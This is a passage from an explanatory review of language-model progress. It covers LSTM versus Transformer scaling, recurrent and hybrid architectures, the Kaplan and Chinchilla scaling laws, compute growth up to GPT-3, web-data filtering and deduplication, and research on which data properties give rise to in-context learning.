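| Loss of 4.4 (2.5 above the floor) | 29 | Short extrapolation for the LSTM |
| Typical compute of 2017 | about 77 | Extrapolation |
| Typical compute of 2023, 1.3 × 10²² operations | 352 | Long extrapolation |

The second row requires some extrapolation. According to the fitted curve, an LSTM would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ operations to reach that loss, but the largest LSTM in the experiments used roughly 10¹⁷.

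The figure of 352 applies to a 2017-type Transformer whose developers divide their compute between model size and data as OpenAI recommended in 2020. A better division, which DeepMind published in 2022 with its Chinchilla model, multiplies this by 3.7. Newer components and mixture-of-experts designs, which send each token through only a few of many feed-forward networks, multiply it by another 2.6, bringing the total to 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, where these factors can be added, the change from LSTM to Transformer accounts for 72% of the total.

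Most later refinements contributed little. A Transformer with 2017-style components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern 0.093, and needed only about a third more compute than the modern version, so the original design already had the steeper curve. The mixture-of-experts estimate may be too low, however. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant factor of 2 from earlier literature, while Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found factors of 7 and 20, growing with compute.

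Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain an earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. If their analysis is right, one invention can produce much of this trend when its advantage widens with computing power, so the trend needn't reflect a steady stream of inventions. For example, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers improves in efficiency by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but stays twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers.

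### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing and AI, objected to the "heroic" extrapolation across five orders of magnitude of compute in an essay on an earlier version of the paper, which had somewhat different figures. The LSTM's curve must be extrapolated even further. The published curves reproduce the 2023 figures only if 1.3 × 10²² is the Transformer's budget. The formula for the gain then becomes (a/b)^(1/α) C^(β/α−1), and an LSTM would need about 5 × 10²⁴ operations to match the Transformer, tens of millions of times as many as any LSTM used in the experiments.

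Over such a distance, small errors in the exponents can change the result greatly. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction. When they kept the losses at 10¹⁶ operations as measured, the total gain for 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they kept the coefficients fixed, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million, although this second test also shifts the curves away from the measured results. The total of 3,360 is best read as somewhere between several hundred and tens of thousands. The conclusion that the gap widened within the range they tested is much safer.

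The choice of LSTM is a more serious problem. The largest one has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a memory of 384 numbers, so 19.3 million of its 20.5 million parameters are in the vocabulary table and only about 1.2 million are in its single recurrent layer. The largest Transformer has 16 layers and more than half its parameters outside the table. One layer was the right choice for the LSTMs at these sizes, but it is hard to believe that anyone with 10²² operations available would have built an LSTM with only one. Sutskever and colleagues' translation network already had four layers in 2014.

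Tuning may also have favoured the Transformer. During training, the signal that corrects the LSTM's parameters travelled back through only 32 tokens, while the Transformer could learn from connections across all 128. Settings from earlier work can also suit new conditions poorly. One small LSTM had a loss of 6.5 with the previously recommended dropout and 5.9 with none, so Gundlach and colleagues removed dropout, but they acknowledge that they may have missed other improvements. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and nobody has put comparable effort into LSTMs.

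The experiments could also make the Transformer's lead look too small. They measure computing power by counting operations, which leaves out the time an LSTM spends waiting for one step to finish before starting the next. Their sequences of 128 tokens are also short for comparing how well networks use context.

### Later tokens in the context

Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers on the same web pages with 1,024 tokens of context, and compared models with equal numbers of parameters, not counting the vocabulary table. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context as well as the Transformers did, but fell behind on later tokens.

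This points to memory as a cause. After ten tokens there is little to remember, and an LSTM can hold most of it. After a thousand, a Transformer still has direct access to every token, while the LSTM has only what it learned to keep. Kaplan and colleagues also found that the loss fell faster along the context in larger Transformers, so bigger models got more out of the same preceding text. This may partly explain why the curves diverge, since additional parameters help more in a network that can still reach the information they would use. However, the comparison matched models by size, not compute, so it can't be converted into a compute-equivalent gain.

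### Could recurrence have done the job?

The LSTM of 2017 was only one kind of recurrent network. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, belongs to a newer kind whose memory follows a linear rule:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜ

Here Aₜ and bₜ may depend on the current token but not on the memory. Two steps of this form always combine into one. For example, halving a number and adding 3, then halving the result and adding 1, is the same as dividing the number by 4 and adding 2.5. A processor can therefore merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on. For 1,024 tokens this takes 10 rounds instead of 1,024 steps. An LSTM's steps don't merge this way because it passes its memory through curved functions that squash large values.

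Danieli and colleagues got around the difficulty with Newton's method, a standard way of solving equations by repeated approximation. Their program starts with a guess for the memory at every position. It replaces the curved functions with straight lines that match them near the guess, solves the resulting linear problem in parallel, and repeats the process with the improved guess. Three repetitions were enough. To keep the calculation manageable, they also simplified the LSTM so that the numbers in its memory no longer mix within the layer.

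At 7 billion parameters, this simplified LSTM had a perplexity of 9.16, compared with 9.55 for a Transformer and 8.62 for Mamba2, the successor of Mamba. Faster software alone does not explain the LSTM's result, because the new network also has the layered structure of a Transformer, with the recurrent part in place of attention, and uses two components from Mamba that the Transformer in the comparison lacked.

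The largest comparison of this kind also favours recurrence. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) analysed 672 training runs, with models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters and budgets of up to 8.5 × 10²² operations. It tested a version of the xLSTM, a descendant of the LSTM, that trains in parallel. This version reached a lower loss than a Transformer at every budget tested.

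They suggest that the xLSTM's advantage comes from handling context with less computation, which lets the same computing budget train a larger model. Transformers and xLSTMs of the same size had about the same loss when each was the best size for its budget. The saving in computation is considerable with sequences of 8,192 tokens and grows with length. The team includes Sepp Hochreiter, a co-inventor of the LSTM, and several members work at NXAI, the company that develops xLSTM. Their Transformers followed the 2023 Llama 2 design, and they measured only loss, not performance on downstream tasks.

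Merrill and colleagues ran a more even-handed comparison of Transformers, purely recurrent networks and hybrids of the two. All the models had between 60 million and 1 billion parameters and used the same data and training settings. The scaling exponents of the three designs were statistically indistinguishable. This seems to contradict Gundlach and colleagues, who found clearly different exponents for Transformers and LSTMs.

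Both results can be true if the LSTM's flatter curve came largely from things other than recurrence. Modern recurrent networks have adopted many stacked layers, residual connections and feed-forward networks from the Transformer, while Gundlach and colleagues' LSTM had one layer and an older training recipe. If so, a good part of the "Transformer" gain comes from the whole architecture and training recipe, not from attention alone. The evidence is inconclusive because the uncertainty ranges around Merrill and colleagues' exponents were wide enough to hide a moderate difference.

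The hybrid differed from the Transformer in having a constant advantage in its use of data. At 7 billion parameters, it needed 35% fewer tokens than the matching Transformer to reach the same loss on web text. Merrill and colleagues projected from their fitted curves that a Transformer would need 1.3 times as many tokens as a hybrid at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times as many at 70 billion. But at a budget of 10²² operations, the projected difference in loss was only about 0.04, and its 95% interval included zero. Even the largest of these factors is small compared with the gap between LSTMs and Transformers.

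So the right kind of recurrent network could probably have achieved much of the fall in loss. The main ideas already existed. The method of merging steps in parallel dates from the 1980s, and Merrill and colleagues cite a recurrent network from 2017 that used linear updates to train in parallel. But no one at the time trained such a network at close to GPT-3's scale, and because loss is an average, it can hide a specific weakness.

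Recurrent networks are weak at exact recall. Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, compared the 7-billion-parameter hybrid with its Transformer counterpart one token at a time. The hybrid's loss was 0.038 lower on content words, such as nouns and verbs, and 0.024 lower on function words, such as "the" and "of". It had almost no advantage on tokens that completed a long sequence repeated from earlier in the text. In controlled tests, the hybrid was better at tracking which person had which role, while the Transformer was better at closing brackets.

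Li and Merrill also examined smaller models with about 1 billion parameters, including one without any attention. This purely recurrent network was worse than both the Transformer and the hybrid at predicting tokens that could be copied from earlier text. In-context learning depends at least partly on such copying. A purely recurrent GPT-3 might therefore have matched the original's loss but been worse at learning from examples in its prompt, the ability that set GPT-3 apart.

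For this reason, most developers who have returned to recurrence since 2024 have kept some attention. NVIDIA and the teams behind the Chinese models Qwen and Kimi have all trained hybrids of the two. *Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models* (2026) cites a controlled comparison at 8 billion parameters in which a hybrid with a small share of attention layers outperformed both pure designs. It also cites a model with hundreds of billions of parameters in which only one layer in eight uses full attention.

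## How do model size, data and computing power trade off against each other?

A fixed training budget forces a choice between a larger Transformer and more text, because both require more computing power. The usual guide to this choice is a scaling law, a fitted formula for how loss falls as parameters, data or training compute grow. Scaling laws also show how far a sudden rise in spending explains the arrival of GPT-3.

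### The first curves came from recurrent networks

In December 2017, six months after the Transformer paper, a group at the Chinese company Baidu published measurements from about 50 years' worth of processor time. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, studied translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For language modelling, they trained LSTMs and another kind of recurrent network on between 0.1% and 40% of the One Billion Word Benchmark, and searched for the best model size at each step. The loss followed a power law:

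loss ∝ D^(−0.066)

where D is the amount of training text. Under a power law, every doubling of D lowers the loss by the same percentage, in this case 4.4%. Halving the loss would take about 39,000 times as much text. The best model size was predictable too: ten times as much text called for about five times as many parameters.

Hestness and colleagues found almost the same exponent for all the recurrent designs they tried. Better designs lowered the curve but didn't make it steeper, whereas Gundlach and colleagues later found a steeper curve for the Transformer than for LSTMs. Hestness and colleagues expected every curve to flatten eventually, when the only remaining error came from the unpredictable part of the data, but none of their real applications reached that point.

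### The case for bigger models

Kaplan and colleagues extended this work to Transformers in 2020. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting the vocabulary table, and their training sets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. The shape of the network made little difference, and a very wide model with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design. The loss depended much more on size, falling by 5% with each doubling of the parameters when data was ample. A tenfold increase in compute, used efficiently, lowered the loss by about 11%.

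They estimated training compute with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6ND

Training a language model takes C ≈ 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. To predict one token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, or 2N operations in total. Calculating how to correct the parameters takes about twice as many, which brings the total to about 6N per token. The formula leaves out the operations that attention uses to compare tokens with each other, which are a small share of the total unless the text is very long relative to the model's width.

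Kaplan and colleagues used this formula to calculate how to divide a computing budget between model size and text, and concluded that "big models may be more important than big data". The best model size grew as C^0.73, where C is the amount of compute, and the amount of text only as C^0.27. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore make the model 5.4 times as large and train it on 1.9 times as much text. They also calculated that training should stop while the loss was still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach.

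OpenAI followed this advice with GPT-3, using only 1.7 training tokens per parameter. Other developers lowered the ratio further. Megatron-Turing NLG, from 2022, had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens, or about 0.5 tokens per parameter.

### Chinchilla

DeepMind concluded instead that model size and training data should grow in roughly equal proportion. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 Transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In their most direct test, they set nine compute budgets and trained models of many different sizes within each one. For each budget, the loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because the smallest models had too little capacity and the largest used up the budget after too little text. The best model size grew with compute,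 C, as C^0.49, and a second method gave C^0.50. With ten times the compute, the model should therefore be about 3.2 times as large and trained on about 3.2 times as much text.

DeepMind tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its earlier model, Gopher, had used the same amount of compute to train 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, against Gopher's 60.0%. It was also much cheaper to run because it was a quarter of the size.

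Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in a formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss, and N and D are again parameters and tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text. The constants A, B, α and β come from fitting the formula to the training runs.

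The published constants were wrong. They implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although the other two methods, and Chinchilla itself, pointed to about 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph and fitted the formula again. They found that the original error ranges were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 runs. One of Chinchilla's lead authors then confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected formula is:

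L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

### GPT-3 and Chinchilla compared

For GPT-3, the size penalty is 482.01/N^0.3478 ≈ 482.01/8,134 ≈ 0.059, and the data penalty is 2085.43/D^0.3658 ≈ 2085.43/15,788 ≈ 0.132. More than two thirds of GPT-3's avoidable loss therefore comes from too little text.

To find the best division of a budget, one replaces D with C/(6N) and looks for the N at which the loss stops falling. This happens when

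αA/N^α = βB/D^β

and the best N then grows as C^(β/(α+β)), or C^0.51. The last column of the table applies this rule to GPT-3's budget.

| | GPT-3 | Chinchilla | GPT-3's budget, best division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | 70 billion | 53 billion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion | 990 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.7 | 20 | 19 |
| Compute, 6ND | 3.15 × 10²³ | 5.88 × 10²³ | 3.15 × 10²³ |
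| Size penalty | 0.059 | 0.081 | 0.090 |
| Data penalty | 0.132 | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| Predicted loss | 2.009 | 1.974 | 1.992 |

Chinchilla's predicted loss is 0.035 lower than GPT-3's. A little under half of that advantage comes from dividing compute better between model size and data, and the rest from using almost twice as much compute. With the best division, a developer could have matched GPT-3's predicted loss with about 40% less compute. That is a considerable waste, but small compared with the hundredfold differences in compute between generations of models. The losses in the table are the formula's predictions for models trained DeepMind's way on DeepMind's text, not measurements of GPT-3.

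### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between their results and those of Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which developers usually lower towards the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one learning-rate schedule, 131 billion tokens long, for all their models, so a model evaluated early in the schedule had not yet benefited from the lower rate. Two groups tested this explanation in 2024 and found that it accounts for little of the difference.

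*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traced most of the gap to how Kaplan's group counted parameters. The group left out the vocabulary table, which hardly matters for a large model, but the table can hold most of a small model's parameters. By Pearce and Song's formula, a model with 100,000 parameters outside the table has 2.3 million in total, and one with 10 million outside it has 20.2 million. The total therefore grows ninefold, while Kaplan's count grows a hundredfold. If the amount of text also grows ninefold, Kaplan's count gives an exponent of 0.68 instead of the true 0.50.

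To check the idea, they trained five tiny models and analysed the same runs both ways. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the table, almost exactly the two published values.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, repeated Kaplan's experiment and corrected it in stages. They started from his uncorrected exponent of 0.88, which his group had later adjusted to 0.73 to allow for batch size. These are their results on one of two collections of web text:

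| Training and counting method | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's original | 0.835 |
| Also counting the compute of the output layer | 0.706 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.602 |
| Also matching learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 |
| Constant learning rate after warm-up, with settings tuned for each model size | 0.497 |

Warm-up is the opening phase of training, in which the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan's warm-up lasted 1.57 billion tokens, longer than the best total training length for many of the small models. These models therefore seemed to need more text than they did, which made the need for text appear to grow slowly with model size. The last row uses no learning-rate decay and still matches Chinchilla, so decay can't be essential to the result.

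So the disagreement came mainly from the treatment of small models, and it became expensive because developers extrapolated from them to models a hundred times larger. Chinchilla's advice has held up better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that it still holds when the analysis is changed. But the advice considers only the cost of training, not the cost of running the model afterward. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, and that developers who want a model that is cheap to run make it smaller and train it on far more text.

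### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1, June 2018 | 117 million | about 120 billion | about 8 × 10¹⁹ | – |
| GPT-2, February 2019 | 1.5 billion | about 130 billion (assumed) | about 1.2 × 10²¹ | about 15 times |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.14 × 10²³ | about 260 times |

Only the GPT-3 row in the table is firm. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives its compute figure. GPT-1's parameter count comes from Papernotes' *GPT-2*, a commentary. OpenAI put GPT-1's training at about one petaflop/s-day, or a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations a second. GPT-1's token count is calculated from C ≈ 6ND and includes many repeats of the same books.

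OpenAI did not publish how long it trained GPT-2. It presumably made several passes through the model's 40 GB of web text, which comes to roughly 9 billion tokens. The table uses the standard training length from Kaplan and colleagues' experiments as an estimate. Even if this estimate is off by a factor of three, the step to GPT-3 is still very large.

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of notable AI models grew 4.1-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that rate, compute would have increased sixfold in the fifteen months between GPT-2 and GPT-3. The actual increase equalled almost four years of growth at that pace. Training compute for notable language models grew faster, at 9.5-fold a year from June 2017, but even that rate would have produced only a 17-fold increase in fifteen months.

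In the corrected Chinchilla formula, the excess loss above the floor falls with compute C as C^(−0.178) when the budget is well divided, so a sixfold increase in compute removes 27% of the excess. For the model sizes and token counts in the table, the formula gives an excess of 0.49 for GPT-2 and 0.19 for GPT-3, a reduction of 61%. Although the formula is smooth, a sudden rise in spending on compute is enough to produce an abrupt improvement over time. The real GPT-3 also stayed close to the smooth trend, even though Brown and colleagues were extending it by about a factor of a hundred in compute.

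GPT-3 was less unusual among AI systems as a whole. Epoch AI suggests that language models started from a low base and caught up with the largest AI systems around 2020. After that, the compute of the largest language models grew about fivefold a year, close to the general trend. Language models are now the largest AI systems, so they can't outgrow that trend by catching up again.

According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, higher spending has contributed more to the growth of training compute since 2010 than better hardware has. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs has risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

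### Do the laws still hold?

xAI's Grok 4 had the largest training run that Epoch AI lists, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 1,600 times as many as GPT-3's. Companies seldom publish the losses of such models, so the public evidence on these trade-offs comes mostly from much smaller ones.

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their formulas would contradict each other at around 9 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten. Beyond that point, their formula for compute predicted a lower loss than their slowly growing training sets could support. They wondered whether Transformers might reach their best possible performance there. Developers have since trained models with more compute than this. The contradiction depended on Kaplan and colleagues' advice to add text slowly, which developers stopped following after Chinchilla.

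The law's exact form is less certain than its smoothness. Chinchilla's formula adds separate penalties for limited model size and limited data, so extra text helps a small model as much as a large one. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a version that links the two, as Kaplan's formula did. On a large published set of training runs, the two formulas explained 99.5% and 99.8% of the variation. When predicting the loss of models larger than those used for fitting, the new version had about a third of the error (0.47 against 1.48), but its advantage almost disappeared for the most distant predictions (2.32 against 2.46).

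The corrected Chinchilla formula is also hard to extrapolate to the largest computing budgets. For a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, divided well between model size and data, it predicts a loss only 0.047 above the floor, but the estimate of the floor has a standard error of 0.03. The formula therefore isn't a reliable guide to how much further the loss can fall at that scale. The 2025 and 2026 results support smooth scaling at the sizes that researchers can test in public, but they don't establish that the same constants hold for the largest commercial models.

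### What the loss leaves out

A large change in one ability can barely affect the loss, because the loss is an average over all tokens. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model's probability for the right answer rises from 1% to 99%. The model has learned to add, but its loss falls by only 0.0005. According to Kaplan and colleagues, two training runs that differ only in their random starting point can differ in loss by about 0.02, which is about 40 times as much. They warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide "seemingly qualitative changes in capability", just as smooth economic growth does not reveal which technologies are behind it.

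Loss and particular abilities can be only loosely connected, as Gopher and Chinchilla show. The corrected formula gives Chinchilla a loss only 0.026 lower than Gopher's, yet its average score on MMLU was 7.6 points higher. Chinchilla also predicted every type of text in a large test collection better than Gopher did, but it scored worse in four of MMLU's 57 subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic.

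## What did larger and better text collections contribute?

In scaling laws, all tokens count equally, so a page of a physics textbook counts the same as a page of adverts of the same length. Since the Penn Treebank, developers have changed both the kind and the amount of training text, usually at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate.

### From news to the web

| Collection | Year | Size | Contents |
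|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank, training part | 1990s | 0.93 million words | *Wall Street Journal* articles |
| One Billion Word Benchmark | 2013 | 0.8 billion words | News sentences in random order |
| WebText (GPT-2) | 2019 | about 9 billion tokens | Web pages linked from Reddit |
| Filtered Common Crawl (GPT-3) | 2020 | 410 billion tokens | Web pages from 2016 to 2019 |
| FineWeb | 2024 | 15 trillion tokens | English web pages from 96 snapshots |

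In *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling*, Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues (2013) started with 2.9 billion words and had 0.8 billion left after removing duplicate sentences. They also shuffled the sentences, so a model can't learn from them that an answer tends to follow a question.

OpenAI wanted WebText to contain pages that someone had found worthwhile, without paying anyone to review them. Radford and colleagues therefore collected pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma, the site's measure of approval. The 45 million links yielded about 8 million documents after cleaning.

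OpenAI had first tried Common Crawl, a free web archive run by a non-profit organisation, but much of its text was unintelligible. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), the archive samples web addresses at random and releases a new snapshot every month. OpenAI returned to it for GPT-3, using a classifier to select pages that resembled WebText, Wikipedia and books. Brown and colleagues report that filtering and removing duplicates reduced the data from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes, just over 1% of its original size. The filtered pages supplied 60% of GPT-3's training examples, but the model had seen less than half of that text when training ended.

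Developers now train models on far more text. The company Reflection trained its Beam model on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Developers also share much of the work of collecting text. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, with about 70% of its text coming from collections that NVIDIA had published.

### Turning web pages into training text

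Most companies keep their methods for preparing training data secret. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) published theirs in *The FineWeb Datasets*. They tested each step by training models of 1.71 billion parameters that differed only in their data, then comparing the models' average scores on eight benchmarks.

The first step is to extract the text. Common Crawl supplies a text version of each page, but it contains too many menus and other standard phrases. Models trained on text extracted from the raw pages performed better. Penedo and colleagues then blocked adult sites, kept pages that a classifier identified as English, and used rules to remove low-quality and repetitive text. This left about 36 trillion tokens.

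The next step is deduplication, because copied pages waste computation and encourage memorising. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) reports that more than 1% of what most models write is memorised training text. Comparing every pair of documents would take too long, so Penedo and colleagues used a shortcut called MinHash. The program splits each document into overlapping five-word phrases. A hash function gives every phrase a random-looking number, and the program records only the smallest number for each document.

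Suppose one pools the phrases of two documents. Each phrase in the pool is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the documents record the same number only if they share that phrase. The probability of a match is therefore s, the share of the pooled phrases that occur in both. Penedo and colleagues used 112 hash functions in 14 groups of eight, and counted two documents as duplicates if all eight numbers matched in at least one group. The probability of this is

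P = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

P is 5% for documents that share half their phrases, 77% for those that share three quarters, and over 99.9% for those that share nine tenths.

Removing more duplicates did not always produce better models. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots, working back from the newest, only 4 trillion tokens remained and the models hardly improved. The process had discarded about 90% of the text in one snapshot from 2013. A model trained on the discarded text did better than one trained on the remaining text, which had more adverts and keyword lists. Good pages probably stay online for years, so the process deleted them from the old snapshots and kept pages that soon vanished. Removing duplicates only within each snapshot left 20 trillion tokens and produced better models.

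The remaining filters are crude but useful. One drops documents in which 12% or fewer of the lines end with punctuation. This filter and two similar ones removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%.

Selecting for educational value made a bigger difference. Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5, trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings, and kept the pages it scored at least 3. Training on the resulting collection of 1.3 trillion tokens raised the score on the MMLU exam from 33% to 37%, where guessing gives 25%, and on the science questions of ARC from 46% to 57%. Part of the gain came from choosing text that resembles the exams. Models trained on ordinary FineWeb were still better at predicting Reddit posts and general web pages.

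Filtering may matter less for large models. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl with five filtered versions of the same text. A model with 15 million parameters did better with most of the filtered versions than with the raw text, however long it trained. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the raw text eventually gave a lower loss than any filtered version, even though the test texts were clean. Adding documents with their words in random order also eventually helped.

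The comparison favours raw text in one way, because the strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so the models had to train on them repeatedly. But real developers also have to choose between better text and more text. Mohri and colleagues project that training on the 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl they drew on could produce better models than training on a standard filtered version at around 10³⁰ operations. That is about 2,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4, so filtering should still help at present compute budgets.

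### Tasks inside ordinary text

Radford and colleagues wanted varied pages because they contain tasks together with their solutions. One page in WebText quotes somebody who hates the word "perfume" and adds, "It's somewhat better in French: 'parfum.'" To give "parfum" a high probability, a model has to combine the English word with the cue "in French". Doing so lowers the loss, even though nobody labeled the passage as a translation exercise.

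Other tasks appear in the same way. A travel blogger might mention that two tickets at £12 and one at £7 came to £31, a total that a model can predict only by adding. A shop's help page might list the question "Can I return a sale item?" followed by the answer. Forum users write "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") before a summary of their own post.

A system built for one task learns p(output | input), and a system for many tasks has to learn p(output | input, task). In running text, the earlier tokens contain both the input and clues to the task, so next-token prediction can train a model for one task or many. Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough model would learn to perform the tasks because doing so would improve its predictions.

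GPT-2 gave some support to this idea. Its summaries of news articles scored 21.4 for overlap with human ones when "TL;DR:" followed the article, and 15.0 without the cue. The summaries were still not good, since three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0. The translation results were more surprising because OpenAI had tried to remove all pages in other languages from the training data. A later check found only 10 megabytes of French, while earlier systems trained without paired translations had typically used about 500 times as much. GPT-2 still scored 11.5 BLEU from French into English, against 33.5 for the best of those systems. It scored only 5 from English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word using a dictionary.

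The gains also depended on the size of the model. On factual questions, the smallest GPT-2 model did no better than a program that always gives the most common answer for each type of question, such as "who" or "where". The largest model, trained on the same pages, answered 5.3 times as many questions correctly as the smallest.

### Which properties of data produce in-context learning?

The presence of tasks in the training text doesn't fully explain in-context learning, in which a prompt can define a task that is new to the model. Chan, Santoro and colleagues investigated where this ability comes from in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022). They used images of handwritten characters instead of words to control the statistics of the data.

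Chan and colleagues trained a small Transformer on sequences of eight labelled characters followed by a ninth, whose label it had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could succeed by memorising the labels. In some sequences, which they call bursty, the ninth character had also appeared three times among the first eight, so the model could also find the label by looking back. They then tested the model on two unfamiliar characters with arbitrary labels, giving four examples of each. Memorised labels could not help with these, and guessing would be right 50% of the time.

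The models learned to look back when many sequences were bursty and there were many different characters, each rare. Giving a character different labels in different sequences also helped. Ordinary text has similar properties. A minor official's surname is rare overall but may occur ten times in one article, so looking back at its earlier uses helps more than memorising facts about it.

At first, models that looked back were poor at memorising, and the reverse. Language models do both. Chan and colleagues reproduced this by making some characters much more common than others, with the frequency of the character at rank r proportional to

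1/r^α

With α = 1, the most common character appears twice as often as the second and ten times as often as the tenth. At this setting, the model memorised the common characters and still looked back for unfamiliar ones, but with a much larger α it stopped looking back. Word frequencies in natural languages also follow this formula, with α close to 1.

Architecture mattered as well. LSTMs and simpler recurrent networks of the same depth and size did no better than guessing on the unfamiliar characters in any setting Chan and colleagues tried. These were small networks working on images, so a large recurrent language model might not fail in the same way.

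*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) examines how many different tasks a model needs in training before it can learn new ones from a prompt. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, w, which for training came from a fixed set of M lists. The prompt gave up to 16 examples of an input x and a result y = w·x + noise, and the model had to predict y for each new x.

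A model can solve this by memorising the M lists and averaging them, with more weight on those that fit the examples. Or it can use ridge regression, a general method that estimates w from the examples alone:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here the rows of X are the inputs, y is the list of results, I is the identity matrix and σ² is the variance of the noise. Only the second method works well on new tasks. Memorising gives the lowest possible training loss, so one would expect longer training to favour it.

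That is what happened with up to about 16,000 tasks. But between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the effect reversed, and more training brought the model closer to the general method even though this meant a higher training loss. More data can therefore make a model worse at learning new tasks if the data are too uniform. For lists of 16 and 32 numbers, the threshold was roughly two and four times as high, a slow increase considering how quickly the number of possible tasks grows. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to count the tasks in web text, so their threshold can't be used to calculate how large a text collection should be.

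Later experiments found that the general method can also be temporary. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), models trained on a moderate variety of tasks first generalised and later went back to memorising. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) estimates that, in its synthetic setting, this relapse no longer occurs above about 7,000 tasks. Below that number, halving the distance to the threshold roughly quadruples the time before the relapse. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, found that data with many rare items help a model pick the right task under unfamiliar conditions, but make it generalise less well when training data are scarce.

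Evidence from real text is less exact. Few passages on web pages look like a prompt with worked examples. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024) argues that models learn from looser repetition, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and "infant mortality in 2013" in the same document. In *From Copying to Composition* (2026), Yang, Guo and colleagues gave 17 language models prompts in which copying a nearby example led to one answer and following the rule led to another. About a third preferred to copy, and most of the others followed the rule. Training on artificial documents that define something and then ask about it shifted models towards the rule.

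Pretraining may not require human language. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) describes a model that learned from short computer programs generated during training, with no natural text. The model improved on all six tests of in-context learning. A fixed artificial grammar helped mainly with recall. These results fit the other experiments, in which the variety and structure of the data mattered more than their subject.

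### Better data or better models?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge has argued that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data, and suggested testing this by training old and new model designs on old and new text. Epoch AI leaned toward the same view, noting that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on the MMLU benchmark with the same training compute. That comparison can't separate the effect of the text from the effect of the model design.

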